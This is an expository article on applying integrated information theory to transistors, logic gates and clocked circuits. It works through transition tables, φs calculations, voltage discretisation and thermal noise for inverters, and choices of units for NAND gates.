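# Transistors, gates and clocked circuits as units in integrated information theory

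## What the theory asks of a system, and the parts of a digital chip

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first set out in 2004. It is distinctive in having formulas for calculating whether a physical system is conscious, to what degree and in what way, from a complete account of how the system's parts affect one another. The formulas do not refer to biology, so the parts may be neurons, molecules or the components of a computer chip.

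The calculation in integrated information theory needs separate units with discrete states that change in steps. Engineers know how each component of a chip behaves, but the voltages on a chip vary continuously, in continuous time. An engineer can also correctly describe the same chip as transistors, as a network of logic gates or as a set of registers that take new values at each tick of a clock. Tononi and his colleagues conclude that conventional computers are not conscious. The way the theory treats units, states and steps determines how far that conclusion depends on choosing one of these descriptions.

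### What IIT claims

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience: it exists for the one who has it; it is this particular experience; it is a single whole; it has a definite content, neither more nor less; and it has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each property, where "physical" means only that something can affect other things and be affected by them. A set of interacting units qualifies as conscious if it acts on itself, specifies one particular cause and one particular effect, specifies them as a whole in a way its separate parts could not, has definite membership, and has a structure of causes and effects among its subsets. Neither the system's material nor its outward behaviour, however intelligent, affects whether it qualifies.

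Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe definiteness as arguably the only starting property that introspection does not make obvious, though they accept it as a reasonable assumption. For chips, definiteness matters more than the other properties because IIT uses it to determine the level of description.

### Units, states and transition probabilities

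In the theory, a unit is a part of a system that an experimenter can observe and set from outside, and that responds to other parts and affects them. In *Glossary of IIT Terms*, Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024) allow each unit exactly two states, which they suggest reading abstractly as "this way" and "not this way". In a circuit, the states can be called ON and OFF, or 1 and 0.

A transition probability matrix (TPM) describes how the units behave. Each row gives the probability of every possible next state, given one current state of the whole system. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, use an example with two units, A and B. Each behaves like an unreliable AND gate, a component that should turn ON only when both its inputs are ON, and each receives input from itself and from the other. If both are OFF, each has a chance p of being ON at the next step.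 If only one is ON, that unit has chance p and the other has chance p + 0.01. If both are ON, each stays ON with chance 1 − p. The following table uses p = 0.1.

| Present state | Next: both OFF | Next: only A ON | Next: only B ON | Next: both ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both OFF | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Only A ON | 0.801 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Only B ON | 0.801 | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
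| Both ON | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

An experimenter fills in such a table by putting the system into each state, letting it take one step, recording the result, and repeating this until the probabilities are clear. Watching the system run undisturbed would not be enough, because it might never visit some of its states, and two units might change together only because something else drives both. The table for n two-state units has 2ⁿ rows, so twenty units already need more than a million.

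The entries must also satisfy conditional independence, which means that, given the present state, knowing the next state of one unit does not help predict the next state of another. In the bottom row, each unit stays ON with probability 0.9, so both stay ON with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A table would break this rule if, from some present state, two units both went ON half the time and both went OFF the other half. Each unit alone would be ON half the time, so multiplying their probabilities would predict that they end up in different states half the time, when in fact they never do. Under IIT, such a table is not a valid description of two units. Albantakis and colleagues connect the rule to the idea that an experimenter can manipulate a unit independently of the rest. Two points on one piece of metal wire do not meet this condition, since nobody can hold one at a high voltage and the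 other at a low one.

### From the table to φs

System integrated information, written φs ("small phi"), measures how much less a system constrains its own past and next state when it is cut at its weakest point. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) introduced the form that IIT 4.0 uses. φs applies to a system in a particular state, so this example uses the pair above with both units ON.

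The calculation begins by finding the next state that the present state promotes most strongly. Here that is both ON, which has a probability of 0.81 from the present state but only 0.21 when averaged over all four rows, weighted equally. The formula multiplies the probability by the logarithm of the ratio, 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.2105), which comes to 1.57 ibits. The ibit, or intrinsic bit, is the unit for information about one particular state, in ordinary bits, weighted by that state's probability. Ibits do not add up as Shannon's bits do. Adding a purely random unit to a reliable one lowers the total, because the system's influence then spreads over more possible outcomes. A matching calculation looks backwards in time. If all four earlier states were equally likely beforehand, the most probable predecessor of both ON is also both ON, with probability 0.96, and the result is 1.87 ibits.

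The method then severs the connection from B to A by replacing B's influence on A with a coin toss. A's chance of staying ON drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the average of its chances with B ON and with B OFF. The chance that both stay ON falls from 0.81 to 0.45, and the loss is 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.45), or 0.69 ibits. Severing both connections lowers that chance to 0.25 and loses 1.37 ibits. To compare cuts of different sizes fairly, the method divides each loss by the number of connections severed. Both cuts have exactly the same loss per connection, 0.69 ibits, and IIT 4.0 settles such a tie in favour of the larger undivided loss. The losses on the cause side are greater, and φs is always the smaller of the cause and effect values, so φs for the pair is 1.37 ibits under IIT 4.0.

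Cuts are made in one direction at a time because, under IIT, a part that only sends signals to the rest, or only receives them, does not belong to the whole. So φs is zero unless every unit can reach every other through some path of connections. A chain of logic gates that passes signals only from input to output has a φs of zero, however long or intricate it is.

Noise and redundancy can also lower a system's intrinsic information, which is measured in ibits before any cut. Marshall and colleagues calculated it for four interconnected units that all followed fixed rules without error, and found 4 ibits on both the cause and the effect side. When one unit was made noisy, so that it went to its expected state with probability 0.6, both values fell to 1.95. When that unit instead followed the same rule as one of its neighbours, without noise, the values were 1.5 on the cause side and 3 on the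 effect side, because different earlier states could now lead to the same present one. This is common in ordinary logic. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four input combinations.

### Complexes and the exclusion rule

A unit can belong to several sets with a positive φs, but under IIT's exclusion rule only one of them can be a complex. A complex is a set with a higher φs than every set that overlaps it, and only a complex is a candidate for consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, of which the first is OFF and the other two are ON. The first two together have a φs of 0.17 ibits, the first alone has 0.04 and all three have 0.13 (IIT 4.0). The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit is outside it even though it interacts with the others. The calculation uses the present state of outside units as a background condition but does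 not attribute their influence to the complex. After a complex is found, the search is repeated among the remaining units. If overlapping sets tie for the highest value, all of them are excluded and the search moves to the next-highest set that is not tied.

φs decides which set counts. A further quantity, structure integrated information or Φ ("big phi"), gives the amount of consciousness. To find it, the method takes every subset of the complex, in the pair's case A, B and the two together, and asks what cause and what effect that subset fixes within the complex. It then looks for overlaps among those causes and effects, and adds up the integrated information of all of them. A large φs does not guarantee a large Φ, so the two numbers need separate attention.

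The exclusion rule also covers the grain of the description: the size of the units, the definition of their states and the length of a step. Albantakis and colleagues list possible grains for a brain, from whole regions through neurons and molecules down to quarks, with steps from minutes to microseconds and below. In IIT, the right grain is the one with the highest φs, so it is found by calculation rather than chosen for the observer's convenience. The finest units in a description are micro units. A macro unit combines several micro units and must itself pass a test of irreducibility to count as a unit.

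A coarser description of the small pair can have a higher φs than the pair itself. The coarser description is one macro unit that is ON when A and B are both ON, and OFF otherwise. When both are OFF, A and B barely influence each other, since a change in one shifts the other's chances by a single percentage point. The pair's φs is then about 0.005 ibits, while the macro unit's is 0.63. When both are ON, however, the pair's φs is 1.37 and the macro unit's is 0.79 (all values are from IIT 4.0). Only the components' state differs between the two cases. Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) had already argued in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, using an earlier form of the measure, that causal power can be stronger at the coarser level.

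In practice nobody searches every grain. Marshall and colleagues write that the search should in principle include other grains, but they consider only the one at which they define their examples. Grasso and colleagues call the modeller's starting grain an operational assumption, open to revision as knowledge of the system improves. Barrett and colleagues raise a more serious objection. The formulas require a Markovian description, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, and many descriptions of real systems are not Markovian. For example, if a lamp changes on every second tick, its present state is not enough to predict its next one, but its last two states are. If even one possible grain has this kind of memory, φs has no definite value there, and the search for a maximum cannot cover every grain. Barrett and colleagues also say that nobody has run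 the full calculation on a realistic model of any physical system. Their objection is strong against the claim that IIT gives an answer for any object, but weaker against a comparison among grains that do meet the Markov condition, as a well-chosen description of a digital circuit can.

The formulas have also changed. Masafumi Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi published IIT 3.0 in 2014, and IIT 4.0 followed in 2023. Mayner and colleagues circulated a revision in 2025 and published it in *Entropy* in April 2026 as *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. Under this revision, a fully deterministic system scores zero. The version can affect which grain scores highest. With p at 0.05 and both units OFF, the macro unit scores higher than the pair under the earlier measure, but under the revised measure the pair scores higher whenever p is below 0.096. A φs value is therefore hard to interpret without its version,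 so the cases below give the version for each figure.

### The layers of a chip

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on its control terminal controls whether current can flow between two other terminals. Most digital chips use complementary pairs of transistors, in which one conducts when the control voltage is high and the other when it is low. Engineers call the control terminal the "gate", but from here on "gate" always means a logic gate, which is built from transistors.

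A logic gate is a small group of transistors that turns input voltages into an output voltage according to a rule. An inverter uses two transistors and outputs the opposite of its input. A NAND gate uses four and outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Designers treat a low range of voltages as 0 and a high range as 1, a convention called the digital abstraction, and they arrange the circuit so that signals quickly cross the range in between.

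Gates wired in a loop can hold a value after the input that set it has gone. The simplest such circuit, a latch, stores one bit. A flip-flop is a version that takes in a new value only at a particular instant, and a register is a row of flip-flops, often 32 or 64, that together hold a number. A processor connects registers to gates that add, compare and move the numbers, and to control circuits that select the operation according to a stored program. Large processors contain billions of transistors.

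The clock is a shared signal that alternates between high and low, commonly billions of times a second. Flip-flops take in new values at a clock edge, usually when the signal rises. Between edges, changes in voltage pass through the gates and the voltages settle. A designer can then ignore these intermediate voltages and describe the processor as a machine that moves from one set of register contents to the next.

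### Three choices in every case

Anyone applying IIT to this hardware has to settle three things before building a TPM. They correspond to what Barrett and colleagues call the theory's "grainings".

- Which parts are the units: individual transistors, gates, flip-flops, whole registers, or some mixture. The choice fixes how many rows the table has and where a cut can fall.
- Which conditions count as a unit's states. For a wire this means deciding which voltages are 0 and which are 1, and what to do with a voltage that is neither. For a 32-bit register treated as a single unit it means sorting more than four billion possible contents into two groups.
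- How long one step lasts: a few picoseconds, about the time a single transistor takes to switch, or a whole clock cycle, which on a processor running at three billion cycles a second lasts about 330 picoseconds.

The choice of time step limits which parts of a chip can be units. Suppose a modeller lists both flip-flops and the gates between them as units, and sets the step to one clock cycle. If an experimenter forces a gate's output to 1 just after a clock edge and then lets go, the output returns within picoseconds to the value its inputs determine, and no trace of the intervention remains by the next edge. At that step length the gate has no effect on anything, so it cannot be a unit, although it could be one at a step of a few picoseconds.

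## An inverter: turning a continuous voltage into two states

An inverter is the simplest circuit in which a modeller has to turn a voltage into a 0 or a 1. In CMOS, the technology of nearly all digital chips, it consists of two transistors in series between the supply voltage and ground, which is at zero volts. The input wire connects to the control terminals of both transistors, and the output wire connects to the point between them. When the input voltage is low, the transistor next to the supply conducts and charges the output wire to the supply voltage. When the input voltage is high, the other transistor conducts and drains the output wire to ground.

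An inverter on its own has a φs of zero because its output does not feed back to its input. It still illustrates how a modeller gets the entries of a TPM, and analysing any larger circuit requires such entries.

### The transfer curve and the noise margins

The voltage transfer curve of an inverter plots its settled output voltage against its input voltage. From left to right, the curve starts flat at the supply voltage and bends down when the lower transistor starts to conduct. It then falls steeply through a narrow region in which both transistors conduct and pull the output in opposite directions, and levels off at zero. The switching voltage is the voltage at which input and output are equal. The gain at any point is the steepness of the curve there. With a gain of 7, raising the input by 1 millivolt (mV) lowers the output by 7 mV.

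The calculations below use a simplified inverter with a supply of 0.7 V, a typical figure for recent processors. Its output is 0.7 V for any input up to 0.3 V, falls in a straight line to zero as the input rises from 0.3 V to 0.4 V, and stays at zero above that. A real curve has rounded corners. Designers describe such a curve with four voltages:

- VOH, the output voltage that stands for 1, here 0.7 V.
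- VOL, the output voltage that stands for 0, here 0 V.
- VIL, the highest input that still counts as 0, here 0.3 V.
- VIH, the lowest input that counts as 1, here 0.4 V.

On a curve with rounded corners, designers usually place VIL and VIH at the two points where the gain is one. A noise margin is how far a signal's voltage can shift between one gate and the next without leaving its range. The margins are VIL − VOL for a 0 and VOH − VIH for a 1, and both are 0.3 V here. Inputs between 0.3 V and 0.4 V belong to neither range, and designers don't guarantee how the circuit responds to them.

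The steep part of the curve allows long chains of gates to work. Suppose a 1 loses 80 mV along a wire and arrives at 0.62 V. The inverter outputs exactly 0 V and the next one outputs 0.7 V, which restores the full voltage. This works even for an input close to the switching voltage of 0.35 V, because each stage multiplies the distance from that voltage by seven until the output reaches one end of its range. With an input of 0.351 V, successive inverters output 0.343 V, 0.399 V, 0.007 V and 0.7 V. If the gain were below one everywhere, the voltages for 0 and 1 would move closer together at each stage. With a gain of 0.9, a gap of 0.7 V would shrink to about 0.24 V after ten stages.

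### Conduction, charge or voltage

A modeller could define this circuit's state by whether a transistor conducts, the charge on a wire, or the wire's voltage. To compare these options, the modeller can apply IIT's test for a unit, which requires that an experimenter can observe and set the unit and that the unit affects and responds to other parts.

Whether a transistor is conducting is a poor way to define the two states. The two transistors share an input wire, so an experimenter cannot turn one on and leave the other alone without cutting the circuit. Conduction is also a matter of degree, since the current through a transistor that is nominally off falls about tenfold for every 60 to 100 mV taken off its control voltage. Finally, conduction does not determine what the next gate will do, because that gate responds to the voltage on the output wire. Just after the input goes high, the lower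 transistor is conducting but the output wire is still near 0.7 V.

Charge comes closer to defining the two states, because the charge on a wire equals its capacitance multiplied by its voltage, so on any one wire the two quantities carry nearly the same information. A wire with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁶ farads), a plausible figure for a very short connection, needs the charge of about 437 electrons to reach 0.7 V. The same charge on a wire with twice the capacitance gives only 0.35 V, the middle of the excluded range. The same amount of charge can therefore represent 1 on one wire and neither state on another, while a given voltage has roughly the same effect on every inverter of the same design.

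Voltage is the best of the three. An experimenter can set a wire's voltage and measure it, the transistors before the wire determine it, and the transistors after the wire respond to it. Its disadvantage for IIT is that it varies continuously.

### How large thermal noise is

A wire's voltage fluctuates constantly because heat keeps electrons moving in and out through whichever transistor is conducting. When the wire is at rest at either end of its voltage range, this thermal noise has a standard deviation of √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance. The standard deviation doesn't depend on the transistor's resistance, because a higher resistance makes the noise stronger but also slows the wire's response to it.

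At 300 K, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by the capacitance, 10⁻¹⁶ farads, gives 4.14 × 10⁻⁵ square volts. The square root, about 6.4 mV, is the standard deviation of the wire's voltage, or about four electrons. The noise margin of 300 mV is about 47 standard deviations. If the noise follows a bell curve that far out, the chance of finding the wire outside its margin at a given moment is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁴.

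That number is not a realistic error rate, because other disturbances are far more likely. A wire's voltage shifts when neighbouring wires switch, the supply voltage dips when many gates switch at once, and charged particles strike the silicon. Part of the margin exists to absorb these disturbances, which leaves less to protect against thermal noise. If they have used up 250 mV, the remaining 50 mV is less than eight standard deviations, and the chance of an error rises to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A chip with ten billion such wires, each sampled three billion times a second, would then have about a hundred thousand errors every second. The error probability in a TPM for a working inverter is tiny but not zero, and its size depends mostly on things outside the inverter. Under the revised measure of Mayner and colleagues, which gives zero to a fully deterministic system, this probability affects φs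 as soon as inverters form a loop.

### The same inverter, four tables

The simplest way to build a table for the inverter is to set the input to a valid 0 or a valid 1, wait for the output to settle, and record it. The result is almost perfectly deterministic, with 0 giving 1 and 1 giving 0.

However, each of the two states covers a range of voltages, and the table entry depends on how likely each voltage is. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, show this with a number that goes up or down by one at random at each step, and a label that is 1 when the number is above a threshold. The chance that the label stays at 1 is the sum, over every number above the threshold, of the chance of staying above it, weighted by how likely that number was to begin with, which the label alone does not give.

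IIT requires a uniform distribution, with equal weights, because, as Albantakis and colleagues argue, a system's causal power must not depend on an observer. An experimenter can hold a wire at 0.36 V and the inverter will respond, even though a wire in a working chip spends almost no time at that voltage. Leaving such voltages out would make the distribution depend on the designer's knowledge of how the chip normally runs.

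The table below compares valid levels with three ways of setting the input uniformly between 0 V and 0.7 V. The last two columns apply IIT 4.0's formula for intrinsic information to the input's effect on the output, weighting the two input states equally.

| How the experimenter sets and labels voltages | Chance that output is 1 when input is 0 | Chance that output is 1 when input is 1 | Ibits, input 0 | Ibits, input 1 |
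|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid levels only | Almost exactly 1 | Almost exactly 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All voltages; 1 means above 0.35 V; inverter switches at 0.35 V | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All voltages; 1 means above 0.35 V; inverter switches at 0.38 V | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All voltages; 1 means above 0.3 V; inverter switches at 0.35 V | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

In the second row, the only errors come from inputs so close to 0.35 V that thermal noise can push the output to either state. The error rate of one in a thousand is small, but vastly larger than the rate at valid levels. The third row describes an inverter whose transistors differ slightly from the design, as small transistors commonly do. Its output reads 1 for inputs from 0.35 V to 0.38 V, even though those inputs also count as 1. In the last row, 0 means a valid 0 and 1 means everything else, so part of the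 excluded range counts as 1 but behaves like 0.

Whether the uniform table is close to deterministic thus depends on where the modeller divides the voltages. IIT's rule for choosing a grain would compare the possible divisions by φs, which a single inverter cannot supply. By the ibit values above, the best division is at the inverter's switching voltage. That division assigns 0 or 1 to every voltage in the range that a designer excludes.

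### Voltages without limits

Barrett and Mediano object that no uniform distribution exists for a variable with infinitely many possible values, unless those values fill a closed and bounded range. If a quantity can be any number, probability spread evenly over all the numbers cannot add up to one. Their example is the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no precise limits. They also argue that IIT cannot avoid the problem by using another distribution. One that reflects an observer's information would make consciousness depend on the observer, and one taken from recordings would fail whenever the system later behaves differently. Barrett and colleagues repeated the objection in 2026, alongside another about memory in a system's dynamics that matters most in clocked circuits.

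The 2019 paper, which addressed IIT 3.0, also pointed out that the formula needed a distance between states and that the theory did not specify one for non-binary states. This objection no longer applies, because IIT 4.0 compares probabilities of a single state and needs no such distance. The objection about the uniform distribution still applies, because IIT 4.0 also weights all states equally.

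The supply and ground keep the voltage of every wire in a chip within limits, such as 0 V and 0.7 V, and Kleiner and Tull (2020) note in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* that a uniform distribution is well defined on a closed, bounded interval. The wire therefore doesn't need the method they propose for variables without limits. That method replaces the distribution with a uniform measure, a way of assigning sizes to regions, such as length on a line, and averages over a sufficiently large region. The result may not add up to one, and they do not consider their definitions satisfactory as a general version of IIT.

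The reply works, but the supply voltage is not a hard limit. When an input switches quickly, it can briefly push the output above the supply or below ground. Thermal noise also puts a wire at 0.7 V a few millivolts above that voltage about half the time, and an experimenter can force the wire to 1 V if nothing breaks. Setting a limit gives each table entry a definite value, but that value depends on the limit. If the modeller extends the input range from 0.7 V to 1 V, the 14% error in the last row of the table falls to 8%, because more of the inputs that count as 1 are now safely high. With the division at the switching voltage, the table hardly changes. Barrett and Mediano's random number behaves similarly when it has an upper limit. The label stays at 1 with probability 0.95 if ten values lie above the threshold, and with probability 0.9995 if a thousand do.

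A uniform distribution also depends on which quantity it is uniform over. If every voltage from 0 V to 0.7 V is equally likely, half the probability lies below 0.35 V. The energy stored on the wire grows with the square of the voltage, so if every energy is equally likely, only a quarter lies below 0.35 V. Voltage is the natural choice for a circuit designer, but using it in IIT requires a reason that does not refer to designers. The choice matters less at the level of two states, because IIT weights them equally whatever their widths, and only the spread of probability within each state still has to be specified.

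### Dividing the voltage more finely

Barrett and Mediano consider restricting IIT to discrete states as a possible solution. They say this would need a standard method for dividing a continuous variable into states and a proof that the result stays below some limit however fine the division. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues still called it uncertain whether the result stays below such a limit.

Suppose the input is 0 V and the modeller divides each wire's voltage into evenly spaced levels from 0 V to 0.7 V, with noise able to carry the output slightly past either end. If we again weight all inputs equally, the formula for intrinsic information gives the following values for the effect on the output.

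| Number of levels | Spacing | Chance of the favoured output level | Ibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 mV | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 350 mV | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 70 mV | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 21 | 35 mV | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 36 | 20 mV | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 101 | 7 mV | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 438 | 1.6 mV (one electron) | 0.10 | 0.12 |

As the number of levels increases, the value first rises and then falls towards zero. It rises because finer levels separate outputs that have fully reached 0.7 V from outputs that have only come close, so the favoured level is less likely to occur by chance. Without noise, the value would level off at log₂(7/3), or 1.22 ibits, because three-sevenths of all inputs drive the output fully to 0.7 V. With noise, it falls because the probability spreads over many narrow levels.

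So the value peaks here at a moderate number of levels instead of growing without limit, partly because of the inverter's restoring action. In a circuit that simply copied its input voltage, with the same 6.4 mV of noise, the value would keep rising to about 3.6 ibits at around 27 levels before falling. Less noise would raise that peak, and in a model with no noise the value would have no upper limit.

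Units with several states have also appeared in complete calculations of Φ. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (Gomez, Mayner and colleagues, 2020) extended PyPhi, the standard software for IIT, to such units, using a version of the measure between IIT 3.0 and 4.0. In randomly generated networks, 1,000 of each kind, more states per unit gave a higher average Φ when the number of units was fixed. For example, networks of three units had a higher average Φ with three states per unit than with two, and a higher one still with four.

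Unlike an inverter, however, random networks use all their states. A model of three neurons in the same paper is more like a wire. Each neuron fires if it has not just fired and at least one of the others has. One time in five, it fires twice instead of once. Φ was lower when none, one and two spikes were counted as three states than when the only states were firing and not firing. Whether a neuron fired once or twice had little effect on the others, just as the difference between 0.65 V and 0.7 V has no effect on the next inverter.

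IIT limits each unit to two states, which rules out this approach. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) argues that a unit with three states would need some internal mechanism to tell them apart, so it could not be one of the finest units. The paper applies the same limit to macro units, because otherwise the total would include causal power that belongs to their parts and that cuts between macro units could not reach. A unit with arbitrarily many states could hide an arbitrary amount of causal power.

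The rule answers part of Barrett and Mediano's worry. A unit with k equally weighted states can have at most log₂ k ibits of effect on another, so a two-state unit can have at most one. The rule also makes the choice of division a matter of calculation, since it selects the one with the highest φs. But any way of sorting the levels into two non-empty groups is allowed, so a wire with 438 levels has 2⁴³⁸ − 2 possible divisions, or about 7 × 10¹³¹, of which a handful correspond to the digital abstraction.

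A modeller who wants to keep the intermediate voltages could represent one wire by several two-state units. For the inverter, one unit could record whether the voltage is above 0.3 V and another whether it is above 0.4 V. Gomez and colleagues examined this approach in a model of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and its regulator Mdm2. In the model, p53 has three levels and the other two variables have two each. The standard conversion, which uses one two-state variable for each threshold, left four of the sixteen combined states without a defined successor, because a quantity cannot be above the higher threshold and below the lower one. IIT requires a complete table, and there were 65,536 ways to fill in the missing rows. Two other conversions gave complete tables, but each had a different Φ from the original model. With the standard conversion, the wire's table would also have missing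 rows, because no experimenter can set a wire above 0.4 V and below 0.3 V at once.

The remaining option is to go below the voltage and treat the presence of each electron as a two-state unit. A table for the 437 electrons on one wire would have about 10¹³¹ rows. The experimenter would also have to place each electron separately, which is impossible in practice because electrons in a metal move freely and cannot be told apart. The voltage is therefore the finest-grained property of a wire in a chip that anyone can both observe and set, and it has far more than two values.

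## A NAND gate: four transistors or one unit

An inverter has one input and one output, so the main question is how to divide its voltages into two states. A NAND gate has twice as many transistors and a short internal wire that designers leave out of the gate's description, so a modeller also has to decide whether the units are the transistors, the wires or the whole gate.

### Four transistors and four input cases

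In a static CMOS NAND gate, two transistors connect the supply to the output wire in parallel, so either one can charge it. The other two connect the output wire to ground in series, so both must conduct to discharge it. Each input wire controls one parallel transistor, which conducts when the input is 0, and one series transistor, which conducts when the input is 1. In the example below, input A controls the upper series transistor, next to the output, and input B controls the lower one, next to ground. X is the wire between these two transistors.

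| A | B | Conducting transistors | Output | Wire X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both parallel | 1 | Cut off, keeps its charge |
| 0 | 1 | A's parallel, lower series | 1 | Drains to 0 V |
| 1 | 0 | B's parallel, upper series | 1 | Charges to about 0.45 V |
| 1 | 1 | Both series | 0 | Drains to 0 V |

In the third case, X stays below the 0.7 V supply because the upper transistor conducts well only while its control voltage exceeds the voltage on X by at least a threshold, here 0.25 V.

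### Three models of the same gate

If the four transistors are the units, each either conducting or not, the table has sixteen rows. An experimenter can produce only four of them without cutting wires, because A's two transistors are always in opposite states, and so are B's. Cutting the wires would not make the model work, because whether a transistor conducts depends on its input wire and not on the other three transistors. With the inputs fixed, all sixteen rows would therefore give the same next state.

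The wires make better units. In the next table, outside circuits set A and B, and a step lasts about ten picoseconds, long enough for the voltages to settle. The output wire's present state makes no difference over a step this long, so the table omits it. Every probability in the table is almost exactly 0 or 1.

| A | B | X now | Chance that X is charged next | Chance that output is 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
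| 0 | 0 | Drained | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Charged | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Either | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Either | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Either | 0 | 0 |

If the whole gate is one unit, X disappears and four rows are enough.

| A | B | Chance that output is 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gate-level table predicts the settled output perfectly but omits the charge on X, which depends on the gate's history. When both inputs go to 0, X stays charged if they were previously A = 1, B = 0, and stays uncharged if they were A = 0, B = 1. If X has a capacitance of 0.05 femtofarads, half that of the output wire, its charge amounts to about 140 electrons. If the lower transistor leaks one nanoampere, the charge takes about 20 nanoseconds to drain, or nearly seventy clock cycles at 3 gigahertz.

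X's charge affects the gate's timing. When both inputs go to 1, the gate must remove X's 140 electrons as well as the 437 on the output wire, and the upper transistor barely conducts until X has begun to drain, so the output falls later than it would with X empty. At a step of a few picoseconds, a gate-level table has no single correct entry for "both inputs 1, output still 1", because the next output is 0 if X was empty and may still be 1 if X was charged. This dependence on X's charge makes the gate-level description non-Markovian, and adding X as a unit removes the problem.

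### Coarse-graining and black-boxing

*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) distinguishes two ways of forming a macro unit from smaller ones. In coarse-graining, the macro state depends on how many parts are ON, not which ones, as in the macro unit built earlier from two unreliable AND gates. In black-boxing, the macro state is the state of one output part at the end of the macro step, and the other parts are hidden. For example, a macro unit can copy the second of its two parts and ignore the first.

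A NAND gate suits black-boxing because its parts do different jobs. Averaging the output voltage with the voltage on X would mix a signal with a leftover charge. *Macro vs. Micro* (Albantakis, 2016) shows how to find the rule a black box follows. The experimenter sets the two inputs to each of their four combinations, lets the inside run undisturbed and reads the output. The box in the paper's example is an AND gate. The same procedure produces the four-row table above.

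In simulated networks of logic gates, Hoel and colleagues found that coarse-graining can raise integrated information when the parts are unreliable, or when several earlier states lead to the same present one, because grouping the parts can make the links between states closer to one-to-one. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues give an example using IIT 4.0. Four units form two pairs, all four units are OFF, and each unit is likely to turn ON only when both members of the other pair are ON. Among sets of individual units, either pair alone has the highest φs, 0.044 ibits. If each pair becomes one macro unit that is ON when both members are ON, the system of two macro units has a φs of 1.004 ibits.

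Black-boxing can raise integrated information even when every part is reliable. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues modelled three XOR gates, each taking its inputs from the other two. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Every connection had a delay, represented by a unit that copied its input one step later, so the model had nine units. Φ was 0.25 for the nine units, and 1.875 when each XOR gate and its two delay units were treated as one black box over two steps. Both values use the IIT 3.0 measure, so they are not comparable with φs in ibits.

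The difference comes from how the parts constrain one another. A single delay unit gives no information about the next state of the XOR gate it feeds, because that state also depends on the other input. In the black-boxed system, any two gates determine the next state of the third and constrain the earlier state of all three. Cutting this system therefore damages all of these constraints, while cutting the nine-unit version damages only one.

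A larger model in the same paper contained 55 NOR gates, which output 1 only when all their inputs are 0. The gates formed five groups of eleven, and each group computed the majority of three inputs.

| Description | Units | Step | Φ (IIT 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual NOR gates | 55 | 1 | 0.453 |
| AND and OR gates built from them | 20 | 2 | 0.080 |
| Majority gates built from those | 5 | 4 | 2.333 |

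The value falls at the middle level, AND and OR gates, and then rises above where it started, so coarser units do not consistently score higher or lower. An engineer would consider AND and OR gates a good level of description for this circuit, yet they score the lowest of the three. Many other groupings scored zero because no step length existed at which all their units affected one another.

### The rule that a unit must be irreducible within

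The 2018 method allowed any set of parts to become a black box if all of them contributed to its output and no two boxes shared a part. To test whether the whole system was irreducible, it cut between the smallest parts, including parts inside the same box. *Intrinsic units* rejects this approach. Marshall and colleagues argue that if a system exists as a set of macro units, a cut should not split any of them.

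Once cuts fall only between macro units, the units need their own test. Without one, a modeller could group unrelated parts and obtain a high φs for the grouped system, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as making "something out of nothing". The 2026 rule requires that the parts of a macro unit, treated as a system, have a φs above zero, and that this φs exceed that of any valid system a modeller could build from some or all of the same parts at an equal or shorter step length. The paper calls such a unit "maximally irreducible within". Its φs does not have to exceed that of larger or partly overlapping sets, because the borders between units should be those that give the whole complex its highest φs.

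Weak connections may not be enough for a group of units to pass as a macro unit. In one of the paper's examples, four units sit at the corners of a square, each with a strong link to its horizontal neighbour and a weak influence on itself. Each unit alone has a φs of 0.024 ibits. With no vertical links, a vertical pair has a φs of zero and cannot be a macro unit. If each unit, when ON, raises its vertical neighbour's chance of turning ON by 0.01, the pair's φs becomes 0.005. The pair still fails because this is below the 0.024 of either member. If the increase is 0.25, the pair passes.

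The pair of imperfect AND units from the first worked example also passes. With p = 0.05 and both units OFF, each unit alone has a φs of zero and the pair has a φs of 0.005 ibits. There are fourteen ways to sort the pair's four joint states into two non-empty macro states. The best is the one used earlier, which gives the macro unit a φs of 0.788 under IIT 4.0.

Under the revised measure of Mayner and colleagues, the macro unit loses this advantage when p is below 0.096. The revised measure also requires intrinsic differentiation, meaning that a system must leave itself alternative next states, and at p = 0.05 the macro unit stays OFF with a probability of about 0.997. The pair still satisfies the "irreducible within" rule for all p from 0 to 0.5, so it remains eligible as a unit even where its two parts score higher separately.

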